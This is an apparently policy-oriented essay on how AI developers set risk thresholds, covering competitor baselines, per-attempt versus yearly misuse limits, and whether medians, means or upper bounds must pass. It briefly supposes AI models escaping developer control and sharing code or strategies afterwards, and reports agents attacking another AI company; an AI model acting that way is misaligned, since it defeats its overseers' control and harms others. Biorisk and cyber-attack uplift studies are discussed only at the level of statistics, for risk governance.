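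Some of these policies have changed or may soon change. Google DeepMind had already dropped a broader sentence that made its adoption of the protocols depend on other organisations adopting them. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic has replaced the clause in the table with a different approach.

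Comparisons with competitors are unusual in safety regulation. Williams and colleagues observe that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a rival has killed more passengers. They mention biosecurity as a partial exception, because one more laboratory working on a virus that others already study may add little risk. But those laboratories work under strict oversight, unlike AI developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let developers consider openly available models when deciding how well to protect their own models from theft, but it is less clear whether it allows such comparisons for other safety measures.

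### When a competitor's model leaves total risk unchanged

A developer that cites a competitor's weak safeguards to justify lowering its own needs to know that the other model is equally capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that the change would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues consider all three hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it was unsure whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. Judging a rival's model from press releases and published test scores is harder still. Developers also keep some safeguards secret, so an outsider can easily underestimate them.

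Even with perfect information, total risk stays level only under certain conditions:

- Attackers must know about the competitor's model. Many may simply use the most famous one, so a well-known company that lowers its safeguards could help people who would never have found the alternative.
- Switching must be easy. A model that attackers can download may require expensive hardware and technical skill, while a popular chatbot only requires an account.
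- The two models must not help more together than either does alone. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths and an attacker can combine them.
- Harm must not grow with the number of users. Suppose poor safeguards lead to one serious case of harmful medical advice per million users. A competitor with 10 million users causes 10 cases, and a company with 200 million users that copies its safeguards adds 200 more.

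The comparison with competitors works worst for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, a second model with the same risk can bring the total to almost 2%. The risk could more than double if the systems exchange code or strategies after escaping.

When any one of several sources could cause a disaster alone, the marginal risk from one source can shrink as the risk from the others grows. If ten developers each have an independent 30% chance of building a system that kills everyone, nine of them together create a 96.0% risk. The tenth raises it to 97.2%, a marginal risk of 1.2 points, but would add 30 points if the others posed no risk. A limit of 2 points on marginal risk would therefore allow the tenth developer to continue alongside the other nine, but not alone.

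Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law, where a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its contribution. None of the mines would be liable under the simple "but for" test of causation, which Koessler and colleagues suggest as a minimum for risk thresholds, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

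Koessler and colleagues worry that companies could each behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. Stelling and colleagues similarly worry that measuring risk relative to competitors could let developers weaken their standards together over time.

### The developers' reply

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, argues that a fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that the developer might be unable to keep to that baseline without industry-wide or international standards.

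Anthropic used to commit to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Its current policy drops that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

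The claim that going ahead is better than leaving the field to others is a serious argument about whether to stop, but it doesn't justify measuring risk against a moving baseline. A company can use a fixed baseline, find that it is over its limit, and make that argument openly. Regulators and the public would then know how large the increase is and why the company accepts it. If the company measures against a competitor's model instead, it reports a small increase and doesn't have to explain why it accepts the full one.

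The current Anthropic policy partly follows this more open approach. It commits the company to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the industry-wide risk. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

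These rules cover procedure and disclosure. None of them caps the increase, so the board could approve a series of small increases. However, if all rivals with highly capable models can make strong arguments that those models are safe, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their standard, and to delay development until it does. It also promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

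The weakest part of the developers' reply is the assumption that other companies' risks are unavoidable. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks may be unavoidable for one company at a given moment, but if every company reasons this way, they will all treat as fixed the risks they could reduce together. The assumption is easiest to defend for a dangerous model whose weights anyone can already download, because nobody can recall the copies, and much harder to defend for a rival's model that hasn't been released yet.

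### The draft with a baseline

The invented developer keeps its 0.1% and 0.0001% figures but applies them to marginal risk. Its fifth draft adds:

> Both limits apply to the increase in risk, in percentage points, over a world with no AI models newer than 2023. We estimate this increase as if our models were the only newer ones, and add any harm that people could cause by combining them with other developers' models. The 2023 cutoff stays the same when we or anyone else releases a new model. We also publish our estimate of the total risk from all causes.

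The chemical attack now passes because the model adds only 0.05 points to what the group could do with search engines and textbooks. California's SB 53 makes a similar allowance for information available outside AI models, but not for information available only from a competitor's chatbot.

Now suppose a later model would raise the same group's chance of success from 0.20% to 0.45%, and a competitor's model would already raise it to 0.44%. The increase over the competitor's model is 0.01 percentage points. Under the fifth draft, the increase is 0.25 percentage points, two and a half times the limit. The developer would have to add safeguards or publicly admit that it is going ahead despite exceeding its own limit.

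The fixed date also stops the drift, since the combined effect of ten years of small updates must stay within the same 0.1 points. But the developer's assessors have to keep estimating what attackers could do today with only the AI of 2023, which will become harder each year.

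## Counting attempts, or assuming one: two ways to limit misuse risk

The invented developer's fifth draft limits how much its models may add to the yearly risk of a disaster. For misuse, that increase depends partly on how many people will try to cause a disaster, which a developer knows very little about. It can estimate the number anyway, or it can limit the chance that an attempt would succeed if somebody made one.

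### Attempts, success and harm

Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm from cybercrime by multiplying attempts per year, the chance of success per attempt and the harm per success. The same method works for other kinds of misuse. AI can raise any of the three factors, since a model might encourage more people to try, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or increase the damage from a successful attack.

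An unconditional limit covers the whole product of attempts, success probability and harm. The developer's policy limits exceedance probabilities, so a "success" there means an attack with more than 50 casualties, which already includes the harm. Multiplying the number of attempts per year by the probability that each succeeds gives the expected successes per year. When that number is small, it is nearly the same as the yearly probability of at least one success. Koessler and colleagues give an example of an unconditional limit, under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. That likelihood depends on how many criminals try.

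A conditional-on-attempt limit covers only the chance that an attempt succeeds. A developer can study this chance through experiments with volunteers and tests of its safeguards, but it can't use experiments to find out how many people want to commit mass murder. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, expects uncertainty about intent to be harder to reduce than uncertainty about the other factors, and suggests that government agencies with private information may have more ways to reduce it.

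Under either limit, the policy has to define an attempt. Righetti counts a person who puts in at least a month of effort in a given year as making an attempt. A single question to a chatbot would be a poor unit, because an attacker can ask again. If each question had an independent 1% chance of leading to success, a hundred questions would give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

### Why nuclear security assumes an attack

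Engineers who protect nuclear sites against theft and sabotage have long faced the same choice. *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper by Durán, Wyss and colleagues, explains that attacks on such sites are too rare for good statistics, so analysts often neglect the probability of attack and assess the risk that would exist if an attack occurred. Because risk is calculated as a product, leaving out this probability has the same effect as setting it to one. The usual measure is the chance that a site's security would stop a "design basis threat", an attacker with a stated number of people, weapons and tools who uses the most advantageous plan.

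Accidents are easier to count than attacks. Wyss, Darby and colleagues (2006) describe the events that start accidents as independent, with frequencies that engineers can measure or estimate. A saboteur, however, might wait to disable a pump until its backup is out of service. Attackers look for targets they think they can beat and may switch sites if one looks too well guarded, so the frequency of attacks depends on the defences. It can also change quickly with political events. Durán and colleagues put the uncertainty for extreme, very rare attacks at several orders of magnitude. Norm Rasmussen, who led the 1975 reactor safety study that laid the foundations of modern nuclear risk assessment, concluded that its methods couldn't quantify the risk of deliberate attacks.

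The US Congress later had the National Academies examine whether such methods could help protect the nuclear weapons complex. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) advised against using them to design security at that time, partly because the committee found no comprehensive analytical basis for defining attackers' strategies or the probabilities that those strategies would succeed. This also counts against conditional limits, because they assume an attempt but still require a guess about how attackers would carry it out.

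Assuming an attempt has several drawbacks in nuclear security. One is that the resulting risk can't be compared with accident risk. Suppose the defined attacker has a 1% chance of causing core damage at a reactor. With one attempt per century, the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, which is the American limit on core damage. With one attempt per decade, it is ten times that limit. Without the attempt rate, the operator can't tell whether to spend extra money on guards or on pumps. Durán and colleagues add that conditional risks can't be combined into a total for a site, which makes them hard to use in cost-benefit analysis.

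Another drawback is that the measure gives no credit for deterrence. *Frequency of attack and the safeguards and security risk evaluation process*, a conference paper, describes pressure on the US Department of Energy to use a lower attack frequency in its risk equation because attacks had been so rare. The paper argues that they were rare because the sites were hard targets, not because nobody wanted to attack them. If officials had lowered the frequency in the equation and then cut security because the risk looked small, they could have removed the reason attacks were rare. The paper proposes a way to credit protective measures for the attacks they discourage.

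Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, calls calculating attack probabilities possible but probably not useful for managing risk. Sandia's alternative rates each type of attack by how difficult it would be for the attacker, and aims to make the easiest one harder. This method doesn't need revision whenever attackers' motives change.

A conditional limit still requires a description of the attacker, and the result can depend heavily on that description. Durán and colleagues warn that when a security system is near its breaking point, a slightly stronger attacker can have a much better chance of success. According to *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure*, when American water utilities borrowed the nuclear method, they couldn't establish the attackers' objectives, motives and capabilities, which the method required.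 AI developers are in much the same position, because they have no intelligence service.

### When easier access brings more attempts

Suppose the developer adopts a conditional limit of 1% per attempt, and its model is exactly at the limit. With one attempt per decade, the expected number of successes is 0.001 a year. The developer then makes the model free and easy to use, and attempts rise to two a year. The expected number of successes rises twentyfold to 0.02 a year, but the model still complies with the conditional limit because the chance of success per attempt is still 1%. It would now exceed an unconditional limit of 0.1% a year.

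The same problem affects limits on marginal risk. Let N₀ and P₀ be the attempts per year and the chance of success without the model, and N₁ and P₁ the same quantities with it. The increase in expected successes has two parts:

N₁P₁ − N₀P₀ = N₀(P₁ − P₀) + (N₁ − N₀)P₁

A conditional limit on marginal risk covers only P₁ − P₀, the rise in the chance of success. Suppose that in this example there were 0.1 attempts a year without the model, each with a 0.5% chance of success. The higher chance of success would then add 0.0005 expected successes a year, and the extra attempts would add 0.019, about 97% of the added risk.

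A higher chance of success may lead to more attempts. In Righetti's example, somebody who expects a weapon to take a year of work with a 1% chance of success seems less likely to start than somebody who expects three months and a 20% chance. How a developer releases a model also matters, so Anterola and colleagues' cybercrime estimates rise with easier access.

New attackers may also be less skilled, which makes the average chance of success per attempt misleading. Suppose experts make the original 0.1 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and easy access adds 1.9 attempts a year by beginners, each with a 0.2% chance. Expected successes rise from 0.001 to 0.0048 a year, while the average chance per attempt falls from 1% to 0.24%. A developer that reported only the average would appear to have made its model safer.

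An unconditional limit fails when the estimate of attempts is too low. If assessors expect one attempt in a thousand years, a yearly risk limit of 0.1% allows a model that makes every attempt succeed. If the true rate is one attempt per decade, the expected number of successes is a hundred times what they calculated. A developer that wants to release a model therefore has a reason to prefer low estimates of attempts, which outsiders can hardly check.

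### A trial of success in the laboratory

The best direct evidence on the chance of success comes from a randomised trial of laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks in summer 2025 to work, without human guidance, on tasks that together model the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to have internet access without language models, and 77 to have internet access plus access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

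Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference isn't statistically significant, and with only nine successes the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. But the group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks and had more people complete 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks suggested that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the estimate's uncertainty range includes no effect.

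The trial measures success given an attempt, because the researchers recruited people to make the attempt. Its percentages are not the chance that a real attack succeeds, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to hide from the police. A real attacker would lack these advantages but might work for much longer than eight weeks. The models also ran without safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, so the results describe what the models could teach rather than what the public could get from them.

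### From laboratory success to yearly risk

To get from a trial to a yearly risk, an assessor needs the missing factors. Righetti supplies them for one threat, an individual or a group of up to five people who cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The model has six parameters:

- the number of people with a given background
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it
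- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release turns into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

These shares depend on each other. People who succeed in the laboratory are probably unusually capable or determined, so they are more likely to overcome the other obstacles. Multiplying two success rates for the general population would therefore give too low a result, so Righetti adjusts the second rate upwards.

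The report compares the present with a future in which AI enables an extra 10% of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to make an influenza virus and helps attackers plan. Without added safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The work's reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave similar median probabilities of 0.1% for the present and 0.6% for the future with AI.

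The evidence is weakest on how many people would try. For STEM graduates, past cases involving biological and similar weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people per year. A comparison with assassination attempts on American presidents suggests 0.1. Counting people with extreme beliefs gives a lower bound that could be as small as 0.00002, while some survey answers were as high as 100. Righetti settles on 0.03, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3. Public records are a poor guide because they can omit plots that police stopped or attackers abandoned. For the poison ricin, they show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend such an attack.

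Righetti assumes that AI would double the attempt rate for everyone except biologists with a laboratory PhD. The table below multiplies the report's central values together, with the added assumption that people who would fail are as likely to try as people who would succeed. The figures in the last column don't depend on that added assumption.

| Group | Attempts per year | Chance of an epidemic per attempt | Increase per attempt | Added yearly risk |
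|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory PhD | 0.045, unchanged | 2.7% to 5.4% | 2.7 points | 0.12 points |
| STEM graduates | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.07% to 0.73% | 0.66 points | 0.83 points |
| Others | 2 to 4 | 0.007% to 0.07% | 0.06 points | 0.25 points |

If a conditional limit allowed an increase of one percentage point per attempt, the AI would fail for the biologists but pass for STEM graduates and for everyone else. Yet about 90% of the added risk comes from the two groups for which it passes, because they contain far more people. The total increase of 1.2 points would be twelve times an unconditional limit of 0.1 points a year. Righetti's simulations, which draw on ranges instead of single values, give an increase of about 0.9 points.

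### Forecasts of the whole product

Another approach is to ask people for the yearly probability without splitting it into factors. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gain several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The 1.5% figure assumes that models have these abilities but doesn't assume that anyone attempts an attack, so the experts still had to guess how many people would try.

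The institute later linked such forecasts to the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts before the trial's results came out. The median prediction was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without language models and 27% with them, so most respondents expected a much larger effect than the trial found. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% among the 65 who answered again after learning the results.

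Respondents also estimated the risk under imaginary results from a repeat of the trial. If 25% of the group with language models succeeded instead of 5%, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. At 50%, it would be 1.3%. A fivefold rise in laboratory success would slightly more than double the risk, and a tenfold rise would roughly quadruple it. Both answers fit a simple model in which about a third of the original risk grows in proportion to beginners' success and the rest stays the same. It makes sense that some risk would stay the same, because the survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and skilled attackers need less help. If respondents also expected more people to try, the share that grows would be smaller than a third.

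These forecasts can't replace an estimate of misuse risk in a threshold, because they combine accidents with attacks and don't separate changes in the number of attempts from changes in their success rate. They are more useful as a check on a calculation like Righetti's, which gives a baseline of similar size but covers only small groups and a lower death toll.

### Which limit to use

A conditional limit suits rare, catastrophic attacks, for which nobody has a usable frequency estimate. It works well for decisions a developer must make before release, such as how reliable a filter against bioweapon requests has to be. It also continues to apply in years without attacks, when a developer might otherwise conclude that nobody is interested in attacking.

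An unconditional limit suits attacks that happen often enough to leave good records. For phishing, a 1% conditional limit would be nearly meaningless, because it would allow 800,000 successes a year at the 80 million attempts that Anterola and colleagues assume. An unconditional limit is also the right one for decisions that change how many people try, such as offering a model for free or publishing its weights. Governments also need an unconditional figure to compare AI misuse with accidents.

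For catastrophic misuse, a policy can set both limits, so that each covers the other's weakness. With a yearly limit of 0.1% and a conditional limit of 1%, the stricter one depends on the expected number of attempts:

| Attempts per year | Chance per attempt that the yearly limit allows | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | Conditional |
| 0.1 | 1% | Both equal |
| 2 | 0.05% | Yearly |

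The two limits are equivalent at 0.1 attempts a year, which is the yearly limit divided by the conditional one. If a regulator estimates from intelligence that there will be 0.5 attempts a year and wants to keep the yearly risk below 0.1%, it can use this relationship to give developers a conditional limit of 0.2%. Developers could then test their models against that limit without seeing the intelligence behind it. The regulator would have to revise the limit as the threat changed.

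### The draft with a limit per attempt

The invented developer has no such regulator, so it sets both limits itself. It chooses conditional limits that meet its yearly ones at 0.1 attempts a year. Its sixth draft adds:

> Our models must not add more than 1 percentage point to the chance that a misuse attempt causes more than 50 casualties, or more than 0.001 percentage points to the chance that it causes more than 50,000. One attempt is one project by one person or group, however often they use our models. We apply these limits separately to each type of attacker on our published list, even if we expect no attempts. The yearly limits also apply to misuse. Before any change in access, we re-estimate the expected number of attempts.

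The developer could check the 1-point limit with a trial like Hong and colleagues'. On Righetti's rough figures, about a third of beginners who succeed in the laboratory would overcome the other obstacles, and about a fifth of their attacks would cause an epidemic. A 1-point increase in the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic therefore corresponds to an increase of about 15 points in laboratory success. If 6.6% of participants succeed without AI, a standard calculation shows that a trial with about 80 people in each group would usually detect a 15-point increase. No trial could detect an increase of 0.001 points, so for the largest incidents the developer has to rely on estimates of each step.

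Suppose that nobody could succeed without the developer's model, that each attempt with it has a 1% chance of success, and that free access would raise attempts from 0.1 to 2 a year. The model would still meet the conditional limit, but the yearly risk would be about 2%, twenty times the yearly limit. To stay within the yearly limit, the developer would have to cut the chance of success per attempt to 0.05% before offering free access, or restrict access so that fewer people try.

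## Which estimate must pass: median, mean or upper bound

The hypothetical developer's sixth draft limits how much risk its models may add, but doesn't specify which figure from its assessors' range of estimates, such as the median, mean or upper bound, must meet that limit.

Estimates of AI risk have wide ranges. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, attribute this to the lack of historical data, outsiders' limited access to models, and the way developers build them. Training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, so nobody has a blueprint that would predict a model's behaviour. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) concludes that early estimates must rely heavily on expert elicitation, the structured collection of expert judgements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission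 already uses this method for power plants.

Suppose an expert thinks that a model's yearly risk of causing a disaster is probably around 1 in 100,000 but could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The expert thinks the true risk is equally likely to be above or below the median. The 95th percentile, a common choice of upper bound, is the value that the expert is 95% sure the true risk doesn't exceed. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each is. "Central estimate" can refer to either the median or the mean, and in this example they differ by a factor of 50.

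### How one estimate gives three results

Assessors often describe a wide range with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. Take a median of 1 in 100,000 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 1,000. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is:

σ = ln(0.001 / 0.00001) / 1.645 = 2.80

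The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median times e^(σ²/2). Here that is 0.00001 × e^3.92, or about 1 in 2,000. It is σ/2, or 1.4, standard deviations above the middle, which puts it at about the 92nd percentile. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, the three figures give these results:

| Figure | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Passes, 10 times under |
| Mean | 1 in 2,000 | Fails, 5 times over |
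| 95th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | Fails, 10 times over |

The expert is about 80% sure that the true risk is within the limit, yet the mean is five times over it. The mean is so high because about 88% of it comes from the top 5% of the distribution. (A lognormal curve also allows a tiny chance of a risk above 100%, which is impossible, but cutting the curve off there only lowers the mean to about 1 in 2,100.)

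Koessler and colleagues treat how to handle uncertainty as a value judgement that whoever sets a threshold must make. Statistics can show what each choice implies, but not how cautious a society should be.

### The case for the mean

Someone who is unsure how large a risk is should use the mean of their estimate as the probability of the event. Suppose assessors are 90% sure that a safeguard makes a disaster impossible, and think the risk is 1% if it doesn't. Their mean estimate, and so their probability of a disaster, is 10% of 1%, or 0.1%. Their median estimate is zero.

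Calculating expected harm also requires the mean. If a regulator approved 10,000 models, each with the lognormal estimate above, and the errors in the estimates were independent, it should expect about five disasters a year. Multiplying the median by 10,000 would instead give one every ten years.

Means can be added and subtracted even if the risks are linked. This suits the developer's limits on the increase over a baseline. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares mean values with its numerical guidelines when a plant's owner requests a change that affects risk.

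As with heavy-tailed harms, the mean depends mostly on the part of the distribution with the least evidence. A developer could exploit this weakness by dismissing the highest values as implausible. Cutting off the top 5% of the distribution in the example would lower the mean from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 15,000, which is within the limit. The median would barely change, so a reader who saw only the median wouldn't notice.

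### The case for an upper bound

If the upper bound must pass, uncertainty counts against the developer. When nobody knows whether a model's risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, the model fails until there is evidence that the risk is lower. If further tests leave the median at 1 in 100,000 but bring the 95th percentile down to 1 in 20,000, the model passes on the median, mean and upper bound. The developer therefore has a reason to pay for the tests.

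Requiring the upper bound to pass can reject the safer of two models. A model whose risk is known to be 1 in 11,000 can pass a threshold that a model with a mean risk of 1 in 22,000 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 7,400 fails, although the second model's expected harm is half as large.

The mean can be a stricter test than an upper bound such as the 95th percentile. For a lognormal estimate, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile whenever the 95th percentile is more than about 224 times the median. The mean can also be higher when most experts doubt that a danger exists. If assessors think there is a 4% chance that a model carries a 10% risk, and that otherwise it carries none, the 95th percentile is zero but the mean is 0.4%.

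A developer can pass an upper-bound test by choosing confident experts, since narrow ranges give low upper bounds whether or not the confidence is justified. It can also choose a lower percentile, since the 95th is only a convention. In the lognormal example, the 79th percentile is just within the limit.

### The case for the median

A median protects the result from a few experts with extreme estimates. Suppose eight of nine experts put a risk at 1 in 100,000 and the ninth says 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 100,000. The mean is about 1 in 900, and 99% of it comes from the ninth expert's estimate. A regulator could reasonably object to a rule that lets a single expert stop any model.

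If one of nine experts estimates a much higher risk than the others, that expert may be wrong, or may be the only one who has noticed a real problem. The median doesn't reflect how high that estimate is in either case, so it is a poor test for catastrophic risks, where the main worry is often something most people haven't thought of.

The median is also the easiest figure to manipulate. A developer can keep it low by choosing a panel with a majority of sceptics, however worried the other members are. The developer can also split a danger into many scenarios. Suppose experts think each of ten scenarios has an independent 30% chance of being possible at all. The median risk for each scenario is zero, so the medians add up to zero, yet the chance that at least one scenario is possible is about 97%.

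### How wide real estimates are

The cyber risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* show how much experts disagree. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They studied one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms by skilled criminals. They estimated ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the chance of success at each step, for AI systems at five levels of ability on hacking tests. For each of these 50 cases, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth was in between. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

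The researchers gave every expert equal weight and combined the answers by simulation, drawing all the factors in each run from the same expert. The resulting distribution of total risk was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. If the distribution was roughly lognormal, its mean was at least 2.5 times its median.

The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and their disagreement about these grew as the AI became more capable. The mean and the upper bound are therefore likely to rise faster than the median for more capable models, which would make a limit on the median more lenient when caution matters most.

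Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for attacks without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. Experts far from the group's average should presumably be less sure and give wider ranges. Some did, but for others, distance from the average had almost no relationship to the width of the range.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario, with these results for yearly damage in US dollars:

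| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | 8.8 million | 103 million | 1.75 billion |
| A system that solves even the hardest test tasks | 30 million | 196 million | 2.9 billion |

In the first row, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, the median is about USD 124 million and the mean about USD 450 million. The median would meet a limit of USD 200 million, but the mean would exceed it.

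The human experts were less certain still, and they predicted a much larger increase in risk from AI, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. A developer that replaced human experts with simulated ones could therefore lower both its mean and its upper bound without intending to cheat.

The width of a range can affect the mean even when the best guesses hardly change. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to the AI of late 2025, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder these attackers. The experts also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline estimates, which removed part of the upper tail and lowered the mean.

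Anterola and colleagues use point values for every input except the worldwide cost of cybercrime, which has a roughly tenfold interval, and they leave simulating the other uncertainties for later work. A reader therefore can't tell whether the USD 67.9 billion total is closer to a median or a mean. The 60% success rate behind the figure for large firms comes from only ten runs. Its 95% interval is 26% to 88%, which would put that figure anywhere from about USD 8 billion to USD 26 billion.

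### Why upper bounds don't add or multiply

Suppose a developer has two lognormal estimates like the one above, one for biological risk and one for cyber risk, each with a 95th percentile of 1 in 1,000. Adding the two bounds gives 1 in 500. If the errors are independent, this understates the 95th percentile of the total, which is about 1 in 400 because either estimate could turn out to be far too low.

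When the estimates are narrow, adding their upper bounds overstates the total instead. If two estimates have independent errors and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.05% and a 95th percentile of 0.08%, the bounds add up to 0.16%, but the 95th percentile of the total is about 0.14%. Adding the bounds is exact when the two errors move together, for example because both estimates rest on the same guess about the model's skill. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on AI risk tends to overlook links of this kind, so a developer usually can't tell whether its sum is too high or too low.

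The error grows much faster when you multiply upper bounds. The simulated ransomware attack has nine uncertain technical steps, from breaking in to encrypting the victim's files. Multiplying their 95th percentiles gives a 51% chance that an attack succeeds. The simulation gives a 95th percentile of 15%, because it accounts for attackers rarely being lucky at every step.

Multiplying the most likely value for each step doesn't give the most likely value for the whole attack either. For the nine steps, the product is about 11%, but the most likely value for the whole attack is 1.6%. The researchers explain that experts tend to report their most likely value when asked for a best guess, and that combining such values directly is statistically unsound. A developer should therefore fit a distribution to each answer and combine the distributions by simulation.

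### A trigger that uses a lower bound

The capability threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose for the 32-step simulated attack also uses a confidence bound. It triggers stronger safeguards when the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero. This interval is an exact method for estimating a success rate from a fixed number of trials. The stated purpose of the rule is to keep one noisy result from determining the outcome.

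The rule can't do that. The lower end of a 95% interval is the success rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have a 2.5% chance. If the true rate were zero, even one success would be impossible. One completion therefore always puts the lower end above zero, whatever the number of runs:

| Completions in 10 runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
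| 1 | 0.25% to 45% |
| 2 | 2.5% to 56% |
| 3 | 6.7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |

Anterola and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had 2 completions out of 10, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.56 for the rate. The trigger would also have applied after 1 completion out of 10. The interval shows how uncertain the rate is but does not affect the decision.

A rule that one completion is enough may still be a good one. One success proves that the model can complete the attack. Anterola and colleagues also point out that no model before 2026 did so, and that a cut-off such as 5% would be harder to defend than a simple yes or no. But if a policy uses this rule, it should simply say "one completion".

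The rule should also specify how many runs to make, because more runs make it stricter. A model with a 1% chance of completing the attack would trigger the rule 9.6% of the time in 10 runs and 63% of the time in 100. A developer would therefore prefer as few runs as possible. Anterola and colleagues require the number to be fixed in advance, along with the testing setup and a budget of 100 million tokens per run, but they don't say what the number should be.

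A regulator that wanted to keep one lucky run from triggering the rule could require the estimate's lower bound to exceed 5%. That would take at least 3 completions in 10 runs, so GPT-5.5 wouldn't have met the requirement, although OpenAI judged the model dangerous enough to add safeguards.

The opposite mistake, passing a model that exceeds the threshold, is more serious. Any rule based on a lower bound resolves uncertainty in the developer's favor. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed the attack in none of its 10 runs, and Anterola and colleagues list its rate as below 5%, but the interval for that result reaches 31%. A model with a true rate of 10% would fail all 10 runs about 35% of the time.

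If the developer had to show that the rate was low, the upper end of the interval would be the right test. Getting it below 5% would take about 72 runs without a single completion, or 7.2 billion tokens at the proposed budget. That is a lot of testing, but 10 failed runs are too few to show that the rate is below 5%.

### When the risk model itself is wrong

All these ranges describe uncertainty within a risk model and leave out the chance that the model itself is wrong. The nine ransomware experts all gave estimates for the same model, which assumed that defenders wouldn't adapt to AI, that an attack must succeed at every step, and that the danger came from existing kinds of attack. An expert who rejected those assumptions couldn't reflect that in their estimates.

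For example, Anterola and colleagues give two success rates for tier 3 attacks, 8.4% from multiplying the probabilities of the steps and 60% from a simulated network. When they vary the two steps that hold AI models back most in that network, the first figure ranges only from about 5% to 12%. The two methods measure somewhat different attacks, and Anterola and colleagues call the first figure a placeholder, but the first method alone would have given no reason to expect a figure as high as 60%.

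Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the general argument in a paper on very unlikely disasters, with the safety of particle colliders as an example. The probability of a disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the model is right) × P(right) + P(disaster if the model is wrong) × P(wrong)

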